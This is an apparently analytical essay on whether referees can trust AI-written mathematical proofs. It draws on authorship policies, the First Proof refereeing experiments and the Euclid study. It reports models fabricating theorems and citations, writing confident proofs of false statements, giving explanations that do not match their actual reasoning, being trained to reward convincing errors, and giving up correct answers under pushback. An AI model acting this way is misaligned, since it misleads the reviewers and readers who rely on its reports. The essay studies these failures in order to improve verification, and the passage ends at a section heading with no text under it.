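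The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is closer to what mathematics needs. It also excludes AI tools as authors, because they cannot be accountable for all aspects of the work. Authors must check the accuracy of their article before submitting it, and must declare any use of AI, including to generate ideas and to construct or verify proofs.

arXiv, the online repository where mathematicians post their drafts, does not accept AI tools as authors either. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a model's output. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement, which restates arXiv's rule that each author takes full responsibility "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Dietterich's examples of such evidence, according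 to The Next Web, were invented references, a chatbot's remarks to the user left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody had replaced. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) relates.

Dietterich reasoned that after such a slip "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is fair, but the absence of such slips doesn't show that a paper can be trusted. An author can delete the chatbot's remarks and look up the references in an afternoon without correcting a false lemma.

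These rules make signatories responsible for any mistake, including one the model made, but they don't ensure that anyone has checked the proof. The threat of blame will probably make some people more careful, but only if they are able to check the proof. A signatory who can't follow it can only decide whether to risk submitting it, and the odds may be attractive. If a model gets 19 proofs out of 20 right, someone who submits 20 of them unread can expect credit for 19 theorems and blame for one error, which may not be found for years.

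None of these statements on AI requires authors to understand their proofs, although mathematicians have long expected it and AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the norm. Pantsar would keep a human author even when that person contributed almost nothing, so that somebody is accountable and can explain the paper when necessary. But such a person may not be able to explain it.

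Disclosure helps because it at least warns the referee. Pantsar wants the words "an AI-generated proof" in the title, and Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, calls on journals to demand detailed accounts of how authors used AI. The most useful details for a referee would be which parts of the proof a person has worked through and who that person was; the model's name matters less.

### Proofs too large for one author

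COPE's reasoning seems to exclude many human authors too. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but points out that many scientific co-authors cannot either. The standard criteria in medicine require every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. But someone who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and in some large collaborations no one, not even the lead author, can answer for the whole paper.

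Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, and might then have to admit AI systems as authors. They could enforce it strictly and demote many human contributors to a kind of "authorship-lite", which would leave some papers with no full authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. This would fit existing practice best and still exclude AI systems from authorship.

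Mathematics also has giant collaborations. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof is so long that checking all of it takes many people. De Toffoli accepts it as a proof because a community can grasp it in parts even if no individual grasps the whole. De Toffoli also cites the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who argues that no particular step in such a proof has to be taken on someone's word, because for any step some expert could read the argument and be convinced by it.

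So it is better to require that somebody understand and answer for each part of the proof, since requiring one author to understand everything is too strict. An AI-written proof may differ from a large human collaboration in this respect. If a model wrote Lemma 12 and nobody worked through it, no author is accountable for it under Levy's third option. A team could fix this by dividing the proof among its members and saying who checked what. That would be a change for mathematicians, who traditionally list authors alphabetically, as the American Mathematical Society notes, so a referee can't tell from the order of names whom to ask about which part.

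### When a company vouches

A company can bear blame even though its model cannot. It can sign a copyright agreement and declare its conflicts of interest, so COPE's legal objections to AI authors do not apply to it. It also expects to release more mathematics, and if OpenAI published a batch of false theorems, mathematicians would be more skeptical of the next batch. A company could also promise to recheck every paper in a release if one turned out to be wrong, which most individuals could not offer.

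An author's name still has to promise that someone takes responsibility for the proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, notes that the law has largely yet to settle whether an AI's creators are responsible when a car it drives kills someone. The law is unlikely to settle responsibility for an AI's false lemma any sooner.

The company's incentives also differ from an author's. A mathematician who publishes two papers a year has good reason to worry about an error in either. A company that releases 722 papers at once could get several wrong and still boast of its accuracy, so it has less reason to worry about any particular proof. Much of the reputation it protects is with customers and investors, who do not read the proofs. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) advises mathematicians to treat such announcements partly as business communication, and to separate the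 theorem, the proof and its independent verification from the publicity.

The company's name also doesn't establish that anybody checked the proof. Mathematicians tend to want more than one opinion on a proof. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), argue that it is reasonable to wait until several experts have checked a proof before relying on it, because experts with different backgrounds check in different ways and each check makes it less likely that an error survives. De Toffoli doubts that such checks are independent even among humans. Five reviews by the model that wrote the proof would be even less independent. For its guarantee to replace an author's, the company would need to state who or what checked each paper, and how.

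### How far a track record reaches

A model's success rate can still be better evidence than the name of an author the referee doesn't know. Someone who got one proof in seven wrong would have about a 5 per cent chance of writing twenty correct proofs in a row, so an author with twenty published papers and no known errors could still be fairly unreliable. A thousand correct proofs in a row from a model are much stronger evidence of reliability, since even an error rate of 0.3 per cent would make such a run about as unlikely. The author's record also shows only that nobody has noticed a mistake.

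Kontorovich would not rely on a model that wrote 100 papers a day, even if 99 of them were correct. Nothing would mark the incorrect one, so a careful reader would have to check all 100 and might still miss it. Kontorovich thinks that even 99.999 per cent accuracy would not solve this problem. That view seems too strong, because mathematicians already build on a literature that contains errors, and Kontorovich accepts that less than 99 per cent of that literature may be correct.

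The stronger part of the argument is that referees have little basis for suspecting one AI-written paper more than another. Readers of human papers adjust their suspicion to the quality of the exposition, the handling of awkward special cases and what they know of the author. A hundred papers a day from one system differ little in these respects. A referee can use the system's success rate to judge how much to worry on average, but the rate is the same for every paper, so it doesn't help the referee decide which ones to check most closely.

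The rate also has to come from the right kind of problem. Guo illustrates this with two tests from outside mathematics. By August 2026, leading systems had reached roughly 90 to 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a fixed set of reasoning puzzles on which people average about 66 per cent. The same class of systems scored only about 8 to 30 on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, where the human baseline is 100. Guo notes that the exact figures depend on the set-up, but no one could have predicted the second result from the first. Guo also cites experiments in which weak strategies beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting a persistent blind spot, and new attacks got past the defences.

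A mathematician's track record has limits too, but referees know from long experience how far a person's skill transfers between subjects. They have very little such experience with language models, so a model's good record on short combinatorial problems is a doubtful basis for trusting its 90-page proof in geometry.

A model's name is also less specific than a person's. The developer may have replaced the version that earned the record. The same version can answer once in a chat window or run as thousands of agents for days, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate from both. A user can also generate fifty attempts and submit the most convincing one, which selects for persuasiveness, so an error rate measured on single attempts does not apply. A referee who wants to use a model's record therefore needs to know which version wrote the proof, how it was run, what kinds of problem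 the testers set it, and how many failures they left out.

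## Why a plausible AI-written proof can still be wrong

A model's success rate is the same for every paper it writes, so a referee has to judge from the text which papers to distrust. Referees routinely do this with human authors, noticing how assured the writing is, whether the level of detail stays steady, what the author leaves out, and whether the methods and conclusions are what they would expect. These cues can't settle whether a proof is correct, but they help an experienced reader decide where to read more carefully.

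In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl argues that appearance is a poor guide to the quality of AI-written mathematics. She says that a lot of what the leading models write is pretty good, but "all of it looks good". She edits a journal in a subfield where papers are long, technical and hard to referee, and is extremely concerned about AI-written proofs because one minor error can lead a whole argument to a false conclusion.

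Confident writing is evidence that a proof is correct only if correct proofs are confidently written more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of correct human papers are confidently written, but only 30 per cent of those with a fatal error are. Confident writing then triples the odds that a human paper is correct. If a model writes equally confidently whether or not its proof works, its confident writing doesn't change the odds, even if most of its proofs are right.

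### The First Proof experiments

The most useful evidence comes from First Proof, a series of tests that began in February 2026. In *First Proof* (2026), Mohammed Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research. They had already answered the questions but had released the answers only in encrypted form, so a model could not look them up. Human experts had to judge the model's answers.

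Anyone could try the first batch of problems, and nobody formally graded the attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers tested some models and got confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but it concluded that the attempt was wrong after the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

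Before posting the proofs, OpenAI staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some of them after experts had commented. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and in some cases chose the best of several attempts. The company admitted that this was done quickly and was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Most of these steps probably make proofs better on average. But formatting improves the look of a wrong proof as much as a correct one, and someone choosing among several attempts will favour one whose error they can't see.

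The second batch, in June, was much more controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to referee the results. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to try ideas and check its work. The systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees read each one without knowing which system had written it.

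The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. A revision counted as minor if a referee would trust a specialist to fix the flaw without anyone reviewing the correction. So 17 solutions passed and 22 failed, enough of each to see whether the failures looked different.

### Fluent writing and steady detail

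Fluency is a good cue in human papers because it is hard to acquire. People learn to write like specialists by doing the mathematics for years while supervisors and referees correct them. In an online discussion of Riehl's talk (*Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, started by Blanchard, 2025), Matteo Capucci pointed out that when a text looks like the product of a certain kind of thinking, readers also assume that somebody did that thinking.

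A language model learns from papers how specialists in every field write, and it can present a faulty argument in the same style. Idrissi warns that polish can make a gap harder to notice. In First Proof, good writing and correct mathematics did not always go together. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem on matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) generally lucid and readable, but the most crucial step was missing. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) solved a problem about lattices correctly, but one referee complained that the technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that the solution was difficult to check line by line.

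Riehl's "all of it looks good" is a little too strong, at least for specialists, who found plenty to dislike in these texts. One proof, for example, used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. But the specialists had similar complaints about correct solutions, so bad writing did not help them identify the incorrect proofs.

AI-written proofs often differ from human ones in where they give detail. Human authors tend to give the most detail at the difficult steps, partly because writing out routine ones is tedious. A sudden drop in detail may mean that the author got tired or was unsure. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees kept finding that AI solutions treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. One proof explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Idrissi likewise complains that models write at length about elementary points and mention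 the crucial one only in passing.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Euclid's *Elements*. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, they asked three models to prove all 465 propositions and compared the results with the proofs in a classic English translation. The models tended to argue from the foundations where Euclid cited an established result. About 40 per cent of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions, postulates and common notions, against 13 per cent in the human ones. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 702 words per proof, compared with 314 for the human proofs.

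AI models tend to write at length about easy steps and briefly about hard ones, so a referee who takes length as a sign of difficulty may check the wrong pages. For now, it is probably better to look for a suspiciously short paragraph where the problem ought to be hardest, though this works only as long as models keep the habit.

### What "standard" means

Every research paper leaves out some details, so a referee has to judge whether each omission is justified. For example, a proof might involve a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, defined for x between 0 and 1, whose values shrink to 0 at every point. The author needs their integrals (the areas under their graphs) to shrink to 0 as well, and writes that the limit passes under the integral "by standard convergence".

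That sounds harmless. The interval is short, and if every value goes to 0 then it is natural to think that the area does too. But take

fₙ(x) = n²xⁿ(1 − x).

At x = 1 the factor 1 − x is zero. At any smaller x, the power xⁿ shrinks much faster than n² grows. So fₙ(x) tends to 0 at every point. The area, however, is

∫₀¹ n²(xⁿ − xⁿ⁺¹) dx = n²(1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2)) = n²/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

which tends to 1.

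| n | Value at x = 0.9 | Greatest height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.49 | 3.5 | 0.758 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 36.6 | 0.971 |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻⁴⁰ | 368 | 0.997 |

Each graph has a peak at x = n/(n + 1). As n grows, the peak gets taller and narrower and moves towards 1. It eventually passes any fixed point to the left of 1, so the value there tends to 0, but most of the area under the graph always stays under the peak.

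The standard theorem for this situation, dominated convergence, requires a single function that lies above all the fₙ and has a finite area under it. No such function exists here. Near x = 1, any function above all the fₙ must be at least roughly 0.54/(1 − x), and the area under that curve is infinite.

Replacing n² with n gives the functions nxⁿ(1 − x), which never rise above 1. The constant function 1 therefore satisfies the condition, the areas do tend to 0, and "By standard convergence" is a good proof. Since the same three words are wrong for n², a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether the proof is correct.

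A trusted author who writes "standard" has usually found the dominating function, or has done enough similar calculations to notice if there wasn't one. The referee can therefore infer that a competent person considered the condition. The referee may learn nothing from the same word in a model's proof, because the text can be identical whether the model worked out the bound beforehand or wrote "standard" because papers often do at that point.

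Judging by the editors' summaries, nine of the 22 failed First Proof solutions, including all five from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, rested an essential step on a citation or an appeal to standard arguments that did not establish it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the matroid problem covered the easy material at length, but in place of the real justification it gave one vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited several important works that were unrelated to the claim.

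ChatGPT's solution to a geometry problem by Larry Guth quoted a theorem, with a proposition number, that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer in a few steps. The paper contains no such theorem. The quoted statement was essentially the problem itself, so the deduction was circular.

In the most instructive failure, ChatGPT had to show that a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. Its decisive step relied on a published result that guarantees the necessary property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as they are negligible in total. ChatGPT cited the result as if it guaranteed the property everywhere. As with the exponent in the integral, the wrong version looks almost exactly like the right one. ChatGPT had called this property the key point of its solution, and the referees noted that a non-expert would find the error subtle.

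### Familiar methods and expected results

A referee is more inclined to trust a proof that adapts a well-tested method, because the method has worked before and an author who knows it well usually also knows where it stops working.

Closeness to known work is still some evidence that an AI-written proof's overall strategy is sound. One problem in First Proof's second batch was a variant of Richard Schwartz's theorem about how short a paper strip can be and still form a Möbius band (a loop with a half twist). Three of the four systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof, and two of them reused the labels in his paper without crediting it for that part. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Nature that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

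But the fourth system, Princeton's harness running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also used Schwartz's work, and simply applied his theorem to the new problem. The theorem didn't apply, because it is about paper, which bends without stretching, and the maps in the problem changed lengths. Idrissi lists this among the errors that worry him most in AI arguments, along with an extra hypothesis that slips in unnoticed and a construction that the model calls natural without checking that it has the properties the proof needs. He writes that a model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that finding it takes real expertise.

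Expected results can mislead referees for a similar reason. A lemma that agrees with what specialists believe is more likely to be true, and referees check it less carefully. In a human paper, they also have some reason to trust that a proof exists, since an author who calls something a known fact has generally seen it somewhere. On the problem about weighted coin tosses, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each relied on two plausible lemmas and attributed them to the literature, where the referees couldn't find them. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also pointed out that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas is an open conjecture, probably at least as hard as another famous open problem in the area.

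On the matroid problem, ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used a "fact" that was not in the literature either, and its solution did not prove it. After spending a lot of time on this fact, the referees decided that it is probably true but that proving it would take substantial work.

A model learns what lemmas in a field usually look like from the same papers that the field's specialists have read. If it produces a false lemma because the lemma resembles many true ones, a specialist may find it believable for the same reason, so the specialist's agreement is weak evidence that the lemma is true.

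### How training can reward a convincing proof

Models first learn to write mathematics by imitating it, and nearly all the mathematics available to imitate is finished work, because authors publish the argument that succeeded and leave out the failed attempts. In published papers, the phrase "by standard convergence" mostly appears where somebody had good reason to write it. A model trained on those papers learns the kind of passage in which the phrase occurs, which is far easier than learning to tell n from n² in the example above. Good models also learn a lot of the mathematics, but they learn the phrase first, so a model's fluent use of it is little evidence that the model has learned the condition that justifies it.

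Later training, on problems whose answers a program can score, rewards a correct final number even when the reasoning was bad. A proof has no final number to check, so unless it is a formal proof, a person or another model has to grade it, and either can miss errors.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and ten are correct. The grader accepts those ten, but it also misses the error in one out of every five wrong attempts, so it accepts 18 of the other 90. Training then makes the model more likely to write like the 28 accepted attempts, 18 of which are wrong. On an easier problem, where 80 of the 100 attempts are correct, the same grader would accept those 80 and only four wrong ones. Training therefore rewards convincing mistakes most on hard problems, which are the ones that lead to publishable theorems.

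Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this effect is in a particular model, because developers also work to counter it. The OpenAI researcher James R. Lee said in February that the model OpenAI had tried on First Proof was still in training, with more rigorous thinking as a primary aim. Stricter graders reduce the effect, and so does allowing the model to report that it has not found a proof.

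The second batch gives a rough idea of how much that last point matters. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof. On Guth's problem, it returned with the invented theorem. ProofCouncil, which ran mostly on the same underlying model, made some real progress on that problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The two set-ups differed in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the prompt, but it shows that the same model can produce either a false proof or a partial one that is clearly labelled as partial.

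In the third batch, in October, the organisers gave negative marks for wrong solutions to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores. Siege, a harness built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, left five of the ten problems unanswered. The referees judged three of its five submitted solutions correct. Siege had evidently been trained or instructed to hold back, but the fact that it submitted a proof was still far from a guarantee that the proof was correct.

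### Whether experts notice

All three second-batch referees who read the solution with the invented theorem spotted the fabrication. The referees also caught the "almost everywhere" error, which is the kind a tired reader would miss.

The graders worked in much better conditions than a journal referee does. They knew that AI had written every solution. Each solution ran to at most 12 pages and had at least two readers, who met in person and could ask one another about the mathematics. Specialists had already solved every problem. A journal referee typically works alone on a longer paper, with no other solution to compare it with, and might not know that AI was involved. Even so, Lauren Williams calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Some solutions in the first batch were nearly impossible to check for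 correctness, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

We also can't tell from the experiment how many errors the referees missed. To measure a detection rate, the organisers would have needed solutions with known errors, but here the referees' verdict was the only standard of correctness. Any solution with a fatal error that all its readers missed would be among the 17 that passed.

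OpenAI's experience suggests that even careful experts miss mistakes. Its first judgement of problem 2 lasted less than a week once outsiders could examine the attempt. Later in the year, its internal review missed mistakes in eleven important preprints, although the main conclusions survived, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In both cases other people were eager to check the work, which is not true of most papers.

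### Human errors and newer models

Errors are also hidden in the "obvious" steps of human papers, and Riehl gives some of the best evidence for this. Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, was dismayed to find mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Another Fields medallist, Peter Scholze, had doubts about one of his proofs and noticed that all the study groups he knew of had stopped before reaching it. Riehl also shows an AI-written argument with a subtle error and calls it the kind of optimistic mistake that human mathematicians often make.

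Referees have long missed gaps in plausible arguments. But when a human author calls a step "standard", a referee has some reason to trust it, even if that trust is sometimes misplaced. Idrissi, who uses these models all the time, says he is more suspicious of an AI argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows. He adds that this is an empirical matter, and that mathematicians should change their practices if reliable evidence shows that a system makes fewer mistakes than people on a given task.

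The ideal evidence would be a record of where human and AI proofs of the same research theorems went wrong. In the Euclid study, Li and colleagues compared citations rather than where errors occur, but they did count the AI errors. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the *Elements* three times and made nine, seven and ten errors in 465 proofs, or about 2 per cent each time. The two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made none.

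Referees habitually concentrate on the hard parts of a proof, and Opus's errors do seem to have clustered where the mathematics was more complicated, as a human author's would. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental because no proposition went wrong in all three runs, but four went wrong in two runs, when only about half a proposition would be expected to if errors fell at random. The human proofs of the propositions that Opus got wrong were also unusually long, at 755 words on average.

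The errors were not always easy to see. An AI judge classified all the proofs, and a separate check then tested whether the points, angles and circles could lie where each proof put them. Together, these steps flagged 29 Opus proofs as wrong, including 11 that the judge had at first accepted as valid alternative proofs. Euclid's theorems are also among the most familiar in mathematics, so a perfect score on them is little evidence that a proof of a new theorem would be correct.

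Newer models do better on research problems but still make mistakes. First Proof (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten third-batch problems, two more than its predecessor solved in the second batch. ProofCouncil, now running on Astra, solved nine. The two batches had different problems, so some of the gain could be luck. The referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Poor citation is a concern for correctness as well as credit, because many of the June failures were hidden behind a citation.

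Several well-known complaints about AI proofs rest on models that have since been replaced. In Riehl's most striking example, Gemini stated that the sum of two orthogonal matrices (grids of numbers that represent rotations and reflections) is always orthogonal. A current research system is unlikely to make that mistake. Kevin Buzzard's remark, quoted by Kontorovich, that models would happily "paper over any or all cracks in the argument" dates from 2025.

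Kontorovich also calculated that a model which gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 1,000-step argument only about 0.004 per cent of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis runs to 199 pages and has a Lean version. A system that worked as the calculation assumes would almost never produce such a proof.

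The finding that models over-explain routine steps and skip difficult ones comes mainly from GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this habit may be disappearing too, although Idrissi was still describing it in October. The problem with the cues depends less on the model version. Improving a model, or using a harness that has it check its own work, removes the errors that a person or machine can detect. Fewer errors will remain, but they will tend to be the ones that look right.

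OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October is the largest sample so far. The company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues report that another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. Together, these 17 papers are 2.4 per cent of the release, which would be a respectable error rate for human authors too. But this rate includes only errors found in four days, and nobody could have read most of the other 705 papers closely by then.

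## What happens when the referee asks for an explanation

A referee who distrusts a step but cannot show that it is wrong can still ask the author about it. This works surprisingly well with human authors, even when the referee doesn't know what the problem is.

### What a question finds out

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described the natural type of mistake as a spot where "a miracle happens". Everything is clear up to line three and again from line four, but the referee can't see how to get from one to the other. The author either knows whether they left out a paragraph or never had an argument, or finds out while trying to write the paragraph. So the referee can learn whether the gap is in the writing or the proof by asking the author, who does most of the work.

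In the earlier example of the step "by standard convergence", the referee asks which single function lies above all the functions in the sequence. If the functions are nxⁿ(1 − x), the author replies "the constant 1" and adds half a line to the paper. If they are n²xⁿ(1 − x), an honest author looks for such a function, can't find one, and discovers that the step is false. The referee can ask the question in both cases without knowing the answer.

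In one report collected by Greiffenhagen, the referee thought that a theorem was perhaps correct but did not understand one place in its proof, and asked the authors for their argument. The referee added that if the argument failed, one of the paper's main results would collapse.

### Katz and Wiles

The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), the journal's editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. One was Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague of Wiles, who worked through his part with Luc Illusie. In the 1997 television documentary *The Proof* (transcript on the PBS website), Katz recalls that he did nothing in July and August but go through the manuscript line by line. He e-mailed Wiles essentially every day, and sometimes twice a day, to say that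 he did not understand a line or that it seemed wrong.

Wiles easily answered these questions until, at the end of the summer, Katz sent one that seemed innocent at first. Wiles faxed an explanation that did not seem to answer it. Katz wrote back, received another fax, and still wasn't satisfied. By the end of September Wiles had realised there was a real problem in how he had extended a method of Matthias Flach and Victor Kolyvagin.

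Katz had only insisted that Wiles's explanation was inadequate, without producing a counterexample. Wiles, who knew the construction far better, then worked out why. He had every reason to defend the proof, which had been front-page news, but in late November he sent out an e-mail announcing the problem.

Several natural modifications looked promising. Peter Sarnak, a friend of Wiles, compared the attempts to fitting a carpet into a room too small for it, where pushing down one corner makes another pop up. Wiles brought in a former student, Richard Taylor, but small corrections to the original technique still failed. In September 1994 Wiles saw that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would close the gap. Answering Katz's question had taken about a year and required a different argument.

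### Disputes that nobody wins

Other exchanges never reach a clear end. Greiffenhagen heard that authors who fill one gap often have to make changes throughout the paper, which can open new gaps. Referees lose patience after two or three rounds, and one editor's rule was to reject a paper after three failed attempts.

Sometimes neither the author nor the referee can convince the other. The referee can't point to a mistake, only to a step that still seems implausible. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague. They did not think it was correct but could not find an error, and the process was still going on at the time of the interview. Another editor could not get anybody to give a quick opinion on a paper, and eventually learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

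A referee's questions settle whether a proof is correct only if the author notices when their own explanation fails and admits it. An author who always has another explanation ready can keep a false proof under review for a long time.

### Forwarding the question to a model

If the signatory can't follow the proof, they paste the referee's question into a chat window and send back the reply. A model that can prove research theorems can often produce a detailed justification of a single lemma, and the justification may well be correct. The objection that language models cannot explain their proofs is therefore too strong for current systems.

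An expert can be dissatisfied even with a good explanation of a step. In August 2026 OpenAI released a proof about quantum parallel repetition, a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumes that the proof is correct and expects that checking its calculations might take an afternoon. But Yuen wanted to know why anyone would have tried this approach and what else it could prove. Yuen questioned ChatGPT about this for about an hour, but the answers were a frustrating mixture of jargon from several fields, and Yuen still did not understand the proof. These questions are harder than the ones a referee usually asks, and a human author might have struggled with some of them too.

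When a referee asks about a doubtful step and gets a fluent reply, it is hard to know what the reply is evidence of. It may report something the model worked out when it first wrote the proof, or it may be a new argument composed in response to the question. The model may also be going along with the person prompting it, by conceding an objection because the referee raised it or defending the step because the signatory wanted a defence. A report of earlier work is some evidence of how carefully the proof was made, a new argument is evidence about this step only, and mere agreement isn't evidence of anything.

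### Whether the explanation matches the reasoning

Often the model no longer has its original reasoning. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models follow-up questions. They could not carry over Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning from its first answer, and they could carry over GPT-6 Astra's only as an encrypted record. A signatory who opens a new chat and uploads the paper gives the model even less, so the reply is a new argument, whatever it sounds like.

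Even a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, may not be what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order, and rationalised whichever option the model had picked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Anthropic traced the computation inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), found cases where the model made up a plausible derivation to support a given answer and nothing in the text revealed this.

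These results come largely from older models and short questions, so they don't transfer directly to a long proof. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained for reasoning were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison tested only one kind of misleading hint on multiple-choice questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model very probably needs its written working for the hard parts of a 40-page proof, but it needs none to write "by standard convergence", so an explanation of that step is the most likely to be made up after the fact.

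### Whether models defend false steps or abandon true ones

A referee's question is useful if it exposes a false step without casting doubt on a true one. Several recent experiments test one or both of these effects with models, but none uses research proofs.

The closest test of this is *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), which altered 504 competition problems so that each statement was plausible but false, and asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the ten, produced a "proof" 29 per cent of the time. On the problems that originally asked for a proof, the rate was 39 per cent. It was 21.5 per cent where GPT-5 could solve the original, true version, and 47.7 per cent where it couldn't. So a referee who asks a model to justify a false lemma is more likely to receive a bogus justification when the mathematics is harder for the model. GPT-5 is more than a year old,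 and newer models probably do better, since the stronger models in the test generally produced fewer false proofs.

Models can also give up correct answers. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option, which is roughly what a mistaken referee would send. The models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent, and 30.4 per cent when the prompt attributed the argument to GPT-5.1 itself. The experimenters had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so these rates may well be higher than a signatory would see.

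Huang and Zhang checked how models came to change their answers. In one task, a model predicted whether a number in a simple program would pass a threshold after a certain number of rounds, and a user then disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated. It showed numerical work in 15 per cent of its replies when unchallenged and in 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six polite wordings of the challenge. At least 84 per cent of those replies with visible work ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it changed its answer in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no work. In one transcript, Haiku had traced 54 rounds and reached the correct side of the threshold. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a new value that was wrong.

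A referee who received that reply might think the question had exposed an error. The sensible response is to ignore the concession and look for the calculation.

Huang and Zhang also inserted a full derivation with a mistake in one round into the conversation, as if Sonnet had written it. When the user then disputed the answer, Sonnet stuck to it more often than when the wrong answer appeared without a derivation, by 29 percentage points under one wording and 41 under another. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 per cent of replies, and abandoned a correct one in only 6 and 4 per cent. Including a derivation did not protect the answer in every condition, so we should not expect the same figures for proofs. But an AI-written paper is a very long derivation, and a model that has the paper in its context when the referee asks about it may be inclined to defend it.

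The wording of the request can also affect the answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 dropped four of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but none when given criticism of the structure of its reasoning that didn't say the answer was wrong. Twenty cases are very few, but it seems wise for a referee to ask for the missing argument rather than announce that the lemma is false. The signatory can undo this by rewriting the question as, for example, "The referee is confused about Lemma 12, please write a reply", which prompts the model to defend the proof.

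Training a model to stand firm only partly solves the problem, because it may also make the model less willing to correct real errors. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), whose title states this risk, distinguishes yielding to a user who offers no new information from correcting an answer in light of evidence. Katz's last question worked only because Wiles could correct himself in the second way.

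### Repairs that move the error

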